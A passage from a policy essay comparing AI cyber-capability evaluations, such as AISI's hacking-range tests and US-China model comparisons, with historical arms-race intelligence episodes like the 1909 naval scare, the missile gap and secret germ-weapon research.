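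Carter Musheno of CSIS proposes thinking about the missing steps by measuring the "distance to harm". In his scheme, a gate is the point at which a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm, and a ladder is what that actor can use to reach it, such as money, staff, materials, access and expertise. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, regardless of how severe it would be. AI can add rungs to the ladder. A model that explains how to enrich uranium adds almost nothing for someone without centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

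Biology shows why it matters whether a test measures written or physical work, because researchers have tested both. CSIS reports a study in which people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. Those models are now out of date, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. Still, anyone who had seen only the written results would probably have expected a larger effect in the laboratory.

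Musheno wants evaluators to report six things: the harm and its threshold; who the actor is and what they already have; which bottleneck the model removes; what changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; which human and physical obstacles remain; and whether the same skill helps defenders. Zero Energy defines the harm clearly, as control of the research systems. The bottleneck is also fairly clear, since finding a route through such a network normally takes experts. AISI published figures on speed and cost but no human time to compare them with, and the test doesn't measure concealment. The remaining obstacles include getting in from outside and doing something useful with the access. The network's owners could also run the same model to find the route first.

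This approach gives different results for a major power than for a criminal group. The United States and China already have hackers, intelligence on each other's networks and years of practice, so they have most of what an attack requires. A model would probably help them mainly by letting them run more operations at once, perhaps hundreds where a unit could previously run ten. A test that scores one model on one network doesn't measure that increase.

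### How fast results and forecasts go out of date

AISI also tracks what it calls a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

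The revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 means that horizons grow 5.9-fold in a year rather than 2.8-fold. An official planning a two-year network defence programme in late 2025 would have expected horizons to grow eightfold by the end of it. Three months later, the same calculation gave growth of about 34-fold.

These figures are less certain than they look, because only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI relies on expert estimates of human times instead of timing anyone. Other groups have found broadly similar rates with different methods. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software work, imply doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the figure for offensive cyber work at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling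 every six months, safety researchers find*.

Test ranges have become outdated as quickly as forecasts. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, but four closed models had by July. AISI's chief executive told *The Guardian* that the models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI kept raising its forecasts through the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI's published errors have therefore all understated the threat. A test that every strong model passes also can't show the differences between them, because two models that both score 100% may perform very differently on harder tests.

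### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the most detailed public comparison of a Chinese model's hacking skill with that of leading American models. On The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in 6 and 7 of 10. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the best models did so with 20 on average.

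Differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck. But NIST calls the results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on those 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks, so for anyone limited to the public versions of American models, the gap in usable capability is smaller than the gap in these figures.

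In the same month, AISI published an estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI matched each new open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like an American model from February 2026 on short tasks and like one from November 2025 on ranges, so it was 4 to 7 months behind. The open models of early to mid-2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

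A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean that the difference in ability has shrunk. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 8 months, a leader who is 6 to 10 months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On this rough calculation, Chinese developers have sped up but are still about as far behind in ability. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

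China is closer when measured by first success. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. That gap may be the relevant one for a state that can retry unnoticed, because such a state cares most about whether a model can succeed at all. Price also matters, because it limits how often the state can retry. A full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro was much weaker on this range, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with the Anthropic models.

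All these figures compare published Chinese models with closed American ones. Chinese companies or the Chinese military may have stronger unpublished models, and AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. The NCSC's Haigh predicted that open models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would appear during 2027. He used a lag of 4 to 6 months, while AISI's slightly wider range would put their arrival between January and April 2027.

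### Why rivals may misjudge the balance

Governments can count planes and missiles, and can use satellite photographs to see how many silos a state has built. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", which is one reason they expect governments to disagree about who is stronger. A model is a set of files that its owner can copy. A test score doesn't show how many copies the owner can run, what tools they use or whom they attack, and the model's military value depends on all three. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs of the kind AISI measured, but nobody outside the Chinese or American government knows how many real targets either has prepared.

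Cyber weapons make offensive strength even harder to measure, because they work best when the victim doesn't know about them. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without realising that its rival had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its own strength, and even an accurate test of the rival's models wouldn't correct the mistake.

Some scholars doubt that AI could decide a war between nuclear powers. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent system. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. One reply is that even mistaken fear can be dangerous, because a state that wrongly expects a disabling first strike may act quickly in a crisis.

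Current tests can lead officials in both countries to overestimate the American lead. American officials will tend to underestimate China because testers make little effort to bring out Chinese models' best performance and miss whatever China keeps private. Chinese officials will tend to overestimate the United States if they believe the Zero Energy headlines without accounting for the missing defenders and the set-up error. These mistakes could make Washington complacent about its own defences and Beijing more desperate to catch up. The mutual overconfidence that worries Rendall and colleagues would be more likely if Beijing dismissed the published results as boasting, or tested only the public versions of American models, whose safeguards hide much of what they can do.

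## What better knowledge of a rival's weapons changed in earlier arms races

Several governments have badly misjudged a rival's weapons, and historians can now compare their secret estimates with what the rival had. The best-documented cases come from the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and from the Cold War. These cases partly support the view that better knowledge of a rival's weapons slows an arms race, but governments often kept building after learning that the threat was smaller than they had feared.

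In most of these cases a government was studying its rival's weapons, whereas governments mostly test AI models from their own countries. The British and American tests of Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are therefore the closest parallel to spy satellites. Publishing a result about an American model is more like demonstrating a weapon where the rival can watch.

### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, warned ministers that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts ahead of its published timetable. These new battleships made older ones nearly obsolete. Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. Officials had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, when Britain would have 18. The Admiralty now thought Germany would probably have 17 and might have 21.

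Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, shows that the warning was based on real intelligence. Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, reported in October 1908 that shipyards already had contracts for two battleships that the German navy was not due to order until April. Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers and a former naval officer, went to Germany to check. A shipyard in Danzig turned him away, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship had started. He also reported that Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

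Heath and Dawson were right about the early start. At the end of March, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted that he had promised two contracts the previous autumn. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships started early would be ready early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. British visitors had seen excellent shipyards and gun factories, but they knew little about the German navy's hasty design changes or the monopoly supplier that delivered armour late. Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in spring 1912 and did not reach 21 until after war broke out.

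London had also heard a harmless explanation, that German yards were starting early to keep their workers during a slump. Commander Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty this in August 1908, and Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, repeated it in a letter ten days after they met. But officials stopped giving Tirpitz the benefit of the doubt once they found he had done something he had always denied. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that the important point about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they had done or intended.

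Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909 it ordered four, with the option of four more in case Germany was heading for 17. It took up the option in July, partly because Austria-Hungary and Italy were starting to build dreadnoughts too. In March 1910 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that Germany had 13 dreadnoughts finished or under construction (Hansard, 1910), but Britain did not cancel any of its ships. In February 1911 an MP asked him why Britain had gone ahead with the extra ships when the government had justified them only by the possibility of 17 (Hansard, 1911).

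Exchanging facts about shipbuilding looked like a way to prevent another scare. In 1909 Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, suggested that each navy let the other's attaché see how far its ships had progressed. In November 1910 the German chancellor gave Britain official completion dates, but talks about a regular exchange failed. The Admiralty had misjudged completion dates, so an exchange could have helped, but only if the Admiralty had believed the dates it was given. Visits to the yards would have been harder to fake. By then, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain 1898 1912*, many Germans feared an imminent British attack, while the British suspected Germany of building in secret.

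### The bomber gap and the U-2

In the mid-1950s American intelligence officials expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 long-range bombers by 1961. They based this partly on the floor area of Soviet aircraft factories and partly on a 1955 air show. Soviet pilots tricked the foreign attachés at the show into overcounting by flying the same bombers past them again and again, the historian Timothy Naftali said in *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a JFK Library panel discussion. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely for bombers.

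CIA economists then worked out that the factories could not be producing nearly enough aircraft. From July 1956, photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, also showed few heavy bombers on Soviet airfields. The 500 never appeared, and even in 1972 American analysts counted only 195 Soviet heavy bombers and tanker aircraft.

The photographs helped Eisenhower resist demands for more spending, but he couldn't explain his confidence to the public without admitting to the flights. The flights also damaged relations with Moscow. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, reports that Soviet complaints and hopes of an arms agreement led Eisenhower to suspend the flights for sixteen months at the height of the argument about missiles. A summit in Paris collapsed after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

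The fear behind the bomber estimate also remained after the estimate was corrected. Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the JFK Library panel, said that nearly everyone in American intelligence believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. When the bombers did not appear, analysts decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and forecast 500 of them.

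### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour and which no defence could then stop. American officials feared that these missiles could soon destroy American bombers on the ground. Under the most alarming forecast in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960, Soviet planners would have a "high assurance" of severely damaging most bomber bases by about mid-1961.

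In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in service. Early in 1960, American analysts had forecast that it would have 140 to 200 by then. The table shows their successive forecasts for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. Most of the figures come from an essay by two CIA analysts in Bird and Bird, and the last row is from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

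| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA's choice) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | no separate figure |

The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, because it flew the American bombers and would operate the American ICBMs. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and made lower forecasts. Self-interest doesn't explain all the overestimates, though, since the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecasts were still several times too high.

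A more basic problem was that tests showed analysts whether a missile worked, but not how many the Soviets intended to build. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a good space rocket but an awkward weapon. It used super-cooled fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long, and each launcher needed enormous support facilities. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to field only a few and wait for a smaller missile. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and took this as their best evidence that the Soviets would field it widely.

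The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by claiming in February 1959 to have organised mass production of ICBMs. In June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. Naftali said Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared the Americans would take advantage. Late that year Khrushchev decided to cut his conventional forces and spend more on consumers, while investing in missiles that would take years to develop. The historian John Prados added that Khrushchev had a spy, an American colonel who could read the secret estimates. Khrushchev could therefore find out how well his bluff was working.

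Officials who doubted the missile gap had trouble convincing anyone. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators that the Soviets had only about ten operational ICBMs, and they questioned him so aggressively that he ordered a new investigation. Analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles could need up to 500,000 construction workers, but no one had found such a workforce. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was hard to refute because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. An NSA analyst recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the press was reporting that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election, which he won.

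### How the gap closed

The best evidence came from Corona, a series of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to Earth. In August 1960, after thirteen failed attempts, a Corona mission produced more usable photographs than all the U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax. That summer, better satellite photographs showed that many suspected launch sites contained no ICBMs.

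On 21 September 1961, American intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers that could hit the United States and expected no marked increase for some months. They considered these missiles a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. The Air Force still argued for about 50 launchers. The estimate was much less reassuring for Europe, because the State Department text also estimates that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at NATO countries.

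Kaplan said analysts had been reluctant to lower their estimates of the number of Soviet missiles. A country with only a few dozen missiles could not be preparing to disarm the United States, so a low count would have forced the analysts to rethink what the Soviet Union wanted.

### Why the United States still built 1,000 missiles

Better knowledge of the Soviet missile force did not stop the American build-up. An American estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet total at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 and forecast 250 to 350 for mid-1965. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 54 larger Titans.

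One reason is that the decisions to build more missiles began before the evidence was clear. Eisenhower had already started several missile programmes, and in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had to settle on a number that Congress would accept. McNamara later told Kennedy, in a taped conversation played at a JFK Library panel, that the missile gap was a myth that had done "great harm to the nation". Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

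Another reason is that a photograph of a rival's missiles today is little help in predicting how many it will have in five years. The September estimate expected the Soviets to want several hundred launchers eventually, but its forecast stopped at mid-1963. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately, and that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, well above the American total.

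Someone who believes that knowledge calms a race can reply that the American force might have been even larger without it. In June 1961 the Air Force was forecasting 1,150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1965 and 1,450 by mid-1966. If officials had kept taking those figures seriously, the Air Force would have had a much stronger case for several thousand Minutemen. Bird and Bird say that the corrected estimate gave the government its first sound basis in over seven years for deciding which weapons to buy. I think the satellites probably limited the American build-up, but they did not prevent it, and they gave the Soviets no reason to slow down.

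### The announcement of October 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy's government chose to make the findings of the September estimate public. On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Khrushchev had been threatening the Western position in Berlin, and Gilpatric was telling him, America's allies and everyone else that the missile gap did not exist.

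Soviet leaders already knew that they were weaker, but once Washington knew it too and had said so publicly, Khrushchev could no longer bluff. In May 1962 he decided to send missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had hundreds of medium-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. The crisis that followed in October brought the two countries nearer to nuclear war than at any other time.

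Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Khrushchev's decision. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department and later wrote its history, stressed Khrushchev's need to correct a nuclear imbalance that Washington had just exposed. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow also gave great weight to missile power, and to Berlin. Naftali and his co-author Aleksandr Fursenko gave more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion. The speech was at most one cause among several, since the imbalance would have existed without it and Khrushchev made his decision seven months later.

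Earlier American ignorance about the size of the Soviet missile force also contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the missile gap myth helped persuade the United States to put 60 missiles in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. The missiles in Turkey particularly angered Khrushchev, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them to end the crisis. They had gone into service around the time the myth collapsed, so the better estimate came too late to prevent their deployment.

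Even a large and well-known lead did not reassure the Americans. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy's government publicly implied that the missiles in Cuba were overturning the nuclear balance, even though the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. But Gilpatric said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had seen the missiles as a tactical step that would complicate matters with NATO and in Berlin, not as a major strategic move.

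### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the SS-6 missile. Anyone with a suitable radio could pick up its signal, so the US government could neither hide the achievement nor dispute it. Bird and Bird say the launch and the missile test before it led the United States to expand science education and student aid, and to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

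Sputnik gave Americans accurate information about Soviet rockets, but many Americans wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had a force of missiles ready to fire at short notice. Engineers could spend days preparing Sputnik's rocket and had to launch it only once.

Sputnik's launch intensified the race, but it also had a calming effect that few people noticed. Eisenhower's advisers had worried that the Soviets would object to satellites passing over their territory. The Soviets hadn't asked other countries for permission to fly Sputnik over them, which made it harder for Moscow to object when American Corona spy satellites flew over the Soviet Union. This made it easier for the United States to find out how far ahead the Soviets really were.

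### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge his analysts' view of Soviet nuclear forces. Team B saw the same secret evidence as the CIA. Critics had complained, with some justification, that the agency had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s. Team B's panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had paid too much attention to hardware and too little to Soviet aims. The panel believed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

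Some of the panel's claims were badly wrong. It thought the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they turned out to have. It also suggested that they might already have a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, although American intelligence had found no sign of one. The Air Force had reasoned similarly in 1960 about Soviet missiles that had not been found.

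Team B's conclusions reached the press within months, and several of its members later campaigned for higher military spending. The historian Anne Hessing Cahn later argued that the exercise inflated the threat and helped undermine the relaxation of tension between the superpowers. Pipes continued to defend it, and Soviet military writers did write plenty about winning a nuclear war. Team B's contribution to the American build-up that followed is also hard to judge, because the Soviet Union was deploying new missiles and invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

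Team B showed that outside review does not always correct an intelligence agency's errors. A second group can find mistakes in a calculation, but when the dispute is about a rival's intentions, it may replace the agency's assumptions with its own. An outside panel that checked the NSA's benchmark would be more reliable if it examined how well the tests worked than if it tried to judge what China would do with a similar model.

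### Do arms races lead to war?

Statistical research cannot show whether better knowledge of a rival's weapons prevents war, because most studies measure military spending, not what each side knew. The research can help show how much it would matter if AI testing sped up a build-up.

In a 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. But he counted the world wars as many separate conflicts between pairs of countries, so a few exceptional events greatly influenced the result. Paul Diehl counted the cases differently in 1983 and found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars began without one.

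Emery-Xu and colleagues call the evidence on whether arms races lead to war mixed. They cite early work by Lewis Fry Richardson and Wallace that linked rapid arming to war. Horn (1987) found that short bursts of rapid arming did not raise the risk. Sample (1997) found that most arms races made conflict more likely, but not those that involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals. The finding about bitter rivals seems to conflict with the conclusion of Kempkey and colleagues that races are more dangerous between existing rivals. This disagreement matters here because the United States and China are nuclear-armed rivals.

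States often arm because they already expect to fight, so even a strong correlation between arming and war would not prove that arming causes war. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many past arms races wasted money and made war more likely, but that building up can be sensible for a state that only wants security, for example when attack is easier than defence. The statistics therefore don't show whether a build-up that follows an AI test is a mistake or a reasonable response.

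### What separates the calming cases from the inflaming ones

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they may make knowledge of a rival's weapons look less calming than it usually is. Historians have little to write about when a government learns it has nothing to fear and does nothing. Still, some differences between the cases help explain their results.

The effect of accurate information about a rival's weapons depended on who learned it. Secret photographs reassured Eisenhower about Soviet bombers, but they could not reassure voters or most of Congress, who never saw them. Corona satellite photographs later reassured American officials, but they gave Soviet leaders no comfort because the Soviet Union was far behind. Secret AI tests are limited in the same way, since they can reassure only people who see the results, and only if the results don't show that their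 own side is behind.

The size of the gap between rivals also mattered, though not quite as the race models predict. British ministers spent most when they feared that Germany was about to catch up, which fits the idea that closely matched rivals are dangerous. But the Soviet Union, when it was far behind, built up its forces and took the risk of placing missiles in Cuba rather than giving up. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave both responses out of their model.

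Sputnik and Gilpatric's speech each embarrassed the side that appeared weaker and put its leaders under pressure to respond. Secrecy did harm as well as publicity, because Eisenhower did not disclose his evidence and so left politicians and the Air Force free to campaign on claims about Soviet missiles that did not exist. A government might do better to correct exaggerated claims about a threat publicly without boasting about its own superiority, but that would have been difficult in 1961.

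Whether better knowledge changed anything often depended on when it arrived. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, uncertainty about German progress drove the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would not have supported it had he known that Germany would fail. Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but by then the American project had enough momentum to continue. Knowledge also came too late to stop the British dreadnoughts and the Turkish missiles. An accurate test is most likely to restrain a government that has not yet committed money or announced a programme.

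The evidence that calmed fears was also unusually easy to interpret. Once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, analysts could count launchers without trusting anyone's word. An AI test is more like the reports on German shipyards before 1909. Those reports described the facilities accurately, but officials still had to guess how fast Germany would build.

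## Whether a rival can tell defensive testing from weapons development

Distinguishability means how easily an outsider can tell defensive work from offensive work. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of why it matters. In 1909 British officials knew that German yards had started two battleships early, but they had to guess why. Chinese officials who hear that the NSA has measured a model's hacking ability are in much the same position, because even with an accurate score they couldn't tell whether the Americans plan to patch networks or break into them.

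### When defence and attack look alike

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether the weapons that protect a state can also attack its neighbour. If they can't, a state can make itself safer without making anyone else less safe. Combining these two factors gives four possible situations.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
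|---|---|---|
| Defence and attack look alike | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first | Peaceful states still alarm each other, but they can afford to react slowly |
| Defence and attack look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still succeed | Peaceful states don't need offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away by building them |

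Cyber operations probably belong in the top row, and Ferren's doubts about patching suggest the left-hand column. Jervis's discussion of that corner of the table includes the 1950s, when the superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a first strike could destroy. He thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this vulnerability, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. An accurate test that convinced two governments that attackers had the advantage could create the same pressure.

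Diplomats between the world wars disagreed about whether anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said a weapon was one or the other depending on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that many cases were obvious even if nobody could draw a fine line. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon, noting that a fort can't cross a border and that weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive.

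The products of cyber work are fairly easy to classify as defensive or offensive. A patch protects a network and can't be used to break into another one, while an exploit depends on the victim not knowing about the flaw, since a victim who knows can block it. An evaluation is harder to classify because it comes before either of them. Finding a flaw is the first step in both patching and exploiting it, so an outsider has to wait to see what the government does next.

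Even patches don't always reassure a rival, because aggressors want good defences too. Jervis cites the German foreign minister, who said in 1936 that Central European countries would change their foreign policies once German fortifications could keep France out. If only American utilities received a patch, Beijing might suspect that the United States was protecting itself before an attack. Beijing would have much less reason to suspect this if the software maker sent the patch to all its customers, including those in China.

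Jervis's example of submarines is closer still to AI testing. In the 1970s, missile submarines were useful mainly for retaliation, so a state could show that it had no plans for a first strike by giving up research on how to hunt them. But Jervis saw that a peaceful state might need this research to learn how vulnerable its own submarines were. Governments give the same reason for testing AI models. Jervis suggested that the United States might accept a weaker defence against an unlikely threat to reassure the Soviet Union. That would be difficult with AI because models change too quickly for officials to be confident which threats are unlikely.

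### The American germ-weapon studies disclosed in 2001

Biodefense research is the closest precedent for safeguards-off testing, because researchers sometimes build part of a germ weapon to study how to defend against it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows states to keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" but bans weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. The negotiators did not define defensive research or provide any way to detect violations.

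*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001, revealed three secret American projects. The CIA started one of them, Clear Vision, in 1997 after reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet bomb that released germs as a fine mist. American spies failed to obtain one, so the agency built a copy that lacked a fuse and some other essential parts. It then used harmless substitutes to test how well the copy would spread germs in different atmospheric conditions.

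In another project, known as Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy, to show how easily terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless substitutes. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that the experts apparently also wanted to know whether such a factory gave off signs that would help investigators find others.

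Project Jefferson included a plan to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Russian scientists had announced in 1995 that they had put genes from another bacterium into anthrax, and they later reported that Russia's vaccine did not protect hamsters against the modified strain. The Pentagon wanted to know whether its own vaccine would. Russia promised a sample but never sent it, so the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make the strain itself. It had not yet done so when the article appeared.

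Officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had accepted this argument for Clear Vision, but a State Department official said the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the government's arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

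James Leonard, who had led the American delegation at the treaty negotiations, thought the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". He said such experiments could be justified, but governments should do them openly because others assume the worst when a secret programme comes to light. Officials told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same work. They also said the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason President Bush had just rejected a draft agreement on inspections. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied this.

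The anthrax project shows how defensive work can spread suspicion. The Russian scientists said their experiments were peaceful and published the results. The Pentagon was alarmed anyway and planned to make the same strain in secret, for purposes it also considered peaceful. Publishing results may therefore not reassure a rival, although Russia's refusal to share the sample probably added to the Pentagon's alarm.

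Foreign governments reacted less strongly to the American projects than one would expect from this argument. Brugger reports that European governments said nothing in public, although one official feared that other countries would now find it easier to call their own work biodefence. The 11 September attacks, a week after the article, also gave governments more urgent things to discuss. The episode is better evidence that secret defensive work can weaken a shared rule than that it makes rivals arm.

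### Did false beliefs about America drive the Soviet programme?

The Soviet biological programme seems at first to provide the missing evidence. President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Convention, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme, which eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. In *Biohazard*, his account of working in the programme, Alibek wrote that it stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax.

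American deception may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

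Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, at first thought the deception might have had a large effect. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes them as saying that false beliefs about the United States may have caused the "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, their book calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

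Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior scientists. Soviet Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 don't mention the deception either, but they date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so they can't show what leaders believed in 1971. Leitenberg's two positions are compatible, since a false belief could have increased the amount of anthrax without being the reason for the programme.

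Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want the money. Several former members of the programme credited much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw that leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine. Fear of American research probably helped his case, whether or not he shared it.

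This history gives only limited support to the idea that ambiguous defensive work makes rivals arm. Nixon's decision showed American intentions about as clearly as a government can, and Soviet intelligence found no secret American weapons programme in the next two decades, yet the Soviet programme continued. Making defensive work easier to recognise can reassure a rival that is arming out of fear, but not one that has other reasons to arm.

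Openness also helped the Soviets copy American weapons. The US Defense Department published technical details of germ bomblets, and one Soviet design closely resembled an American one described in declassified documents. Leitenberg says nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme. Governments that publish AI tests to reassure rivals should therefore disclose a test's purpose and rules but withhold the tools that made the attack work.

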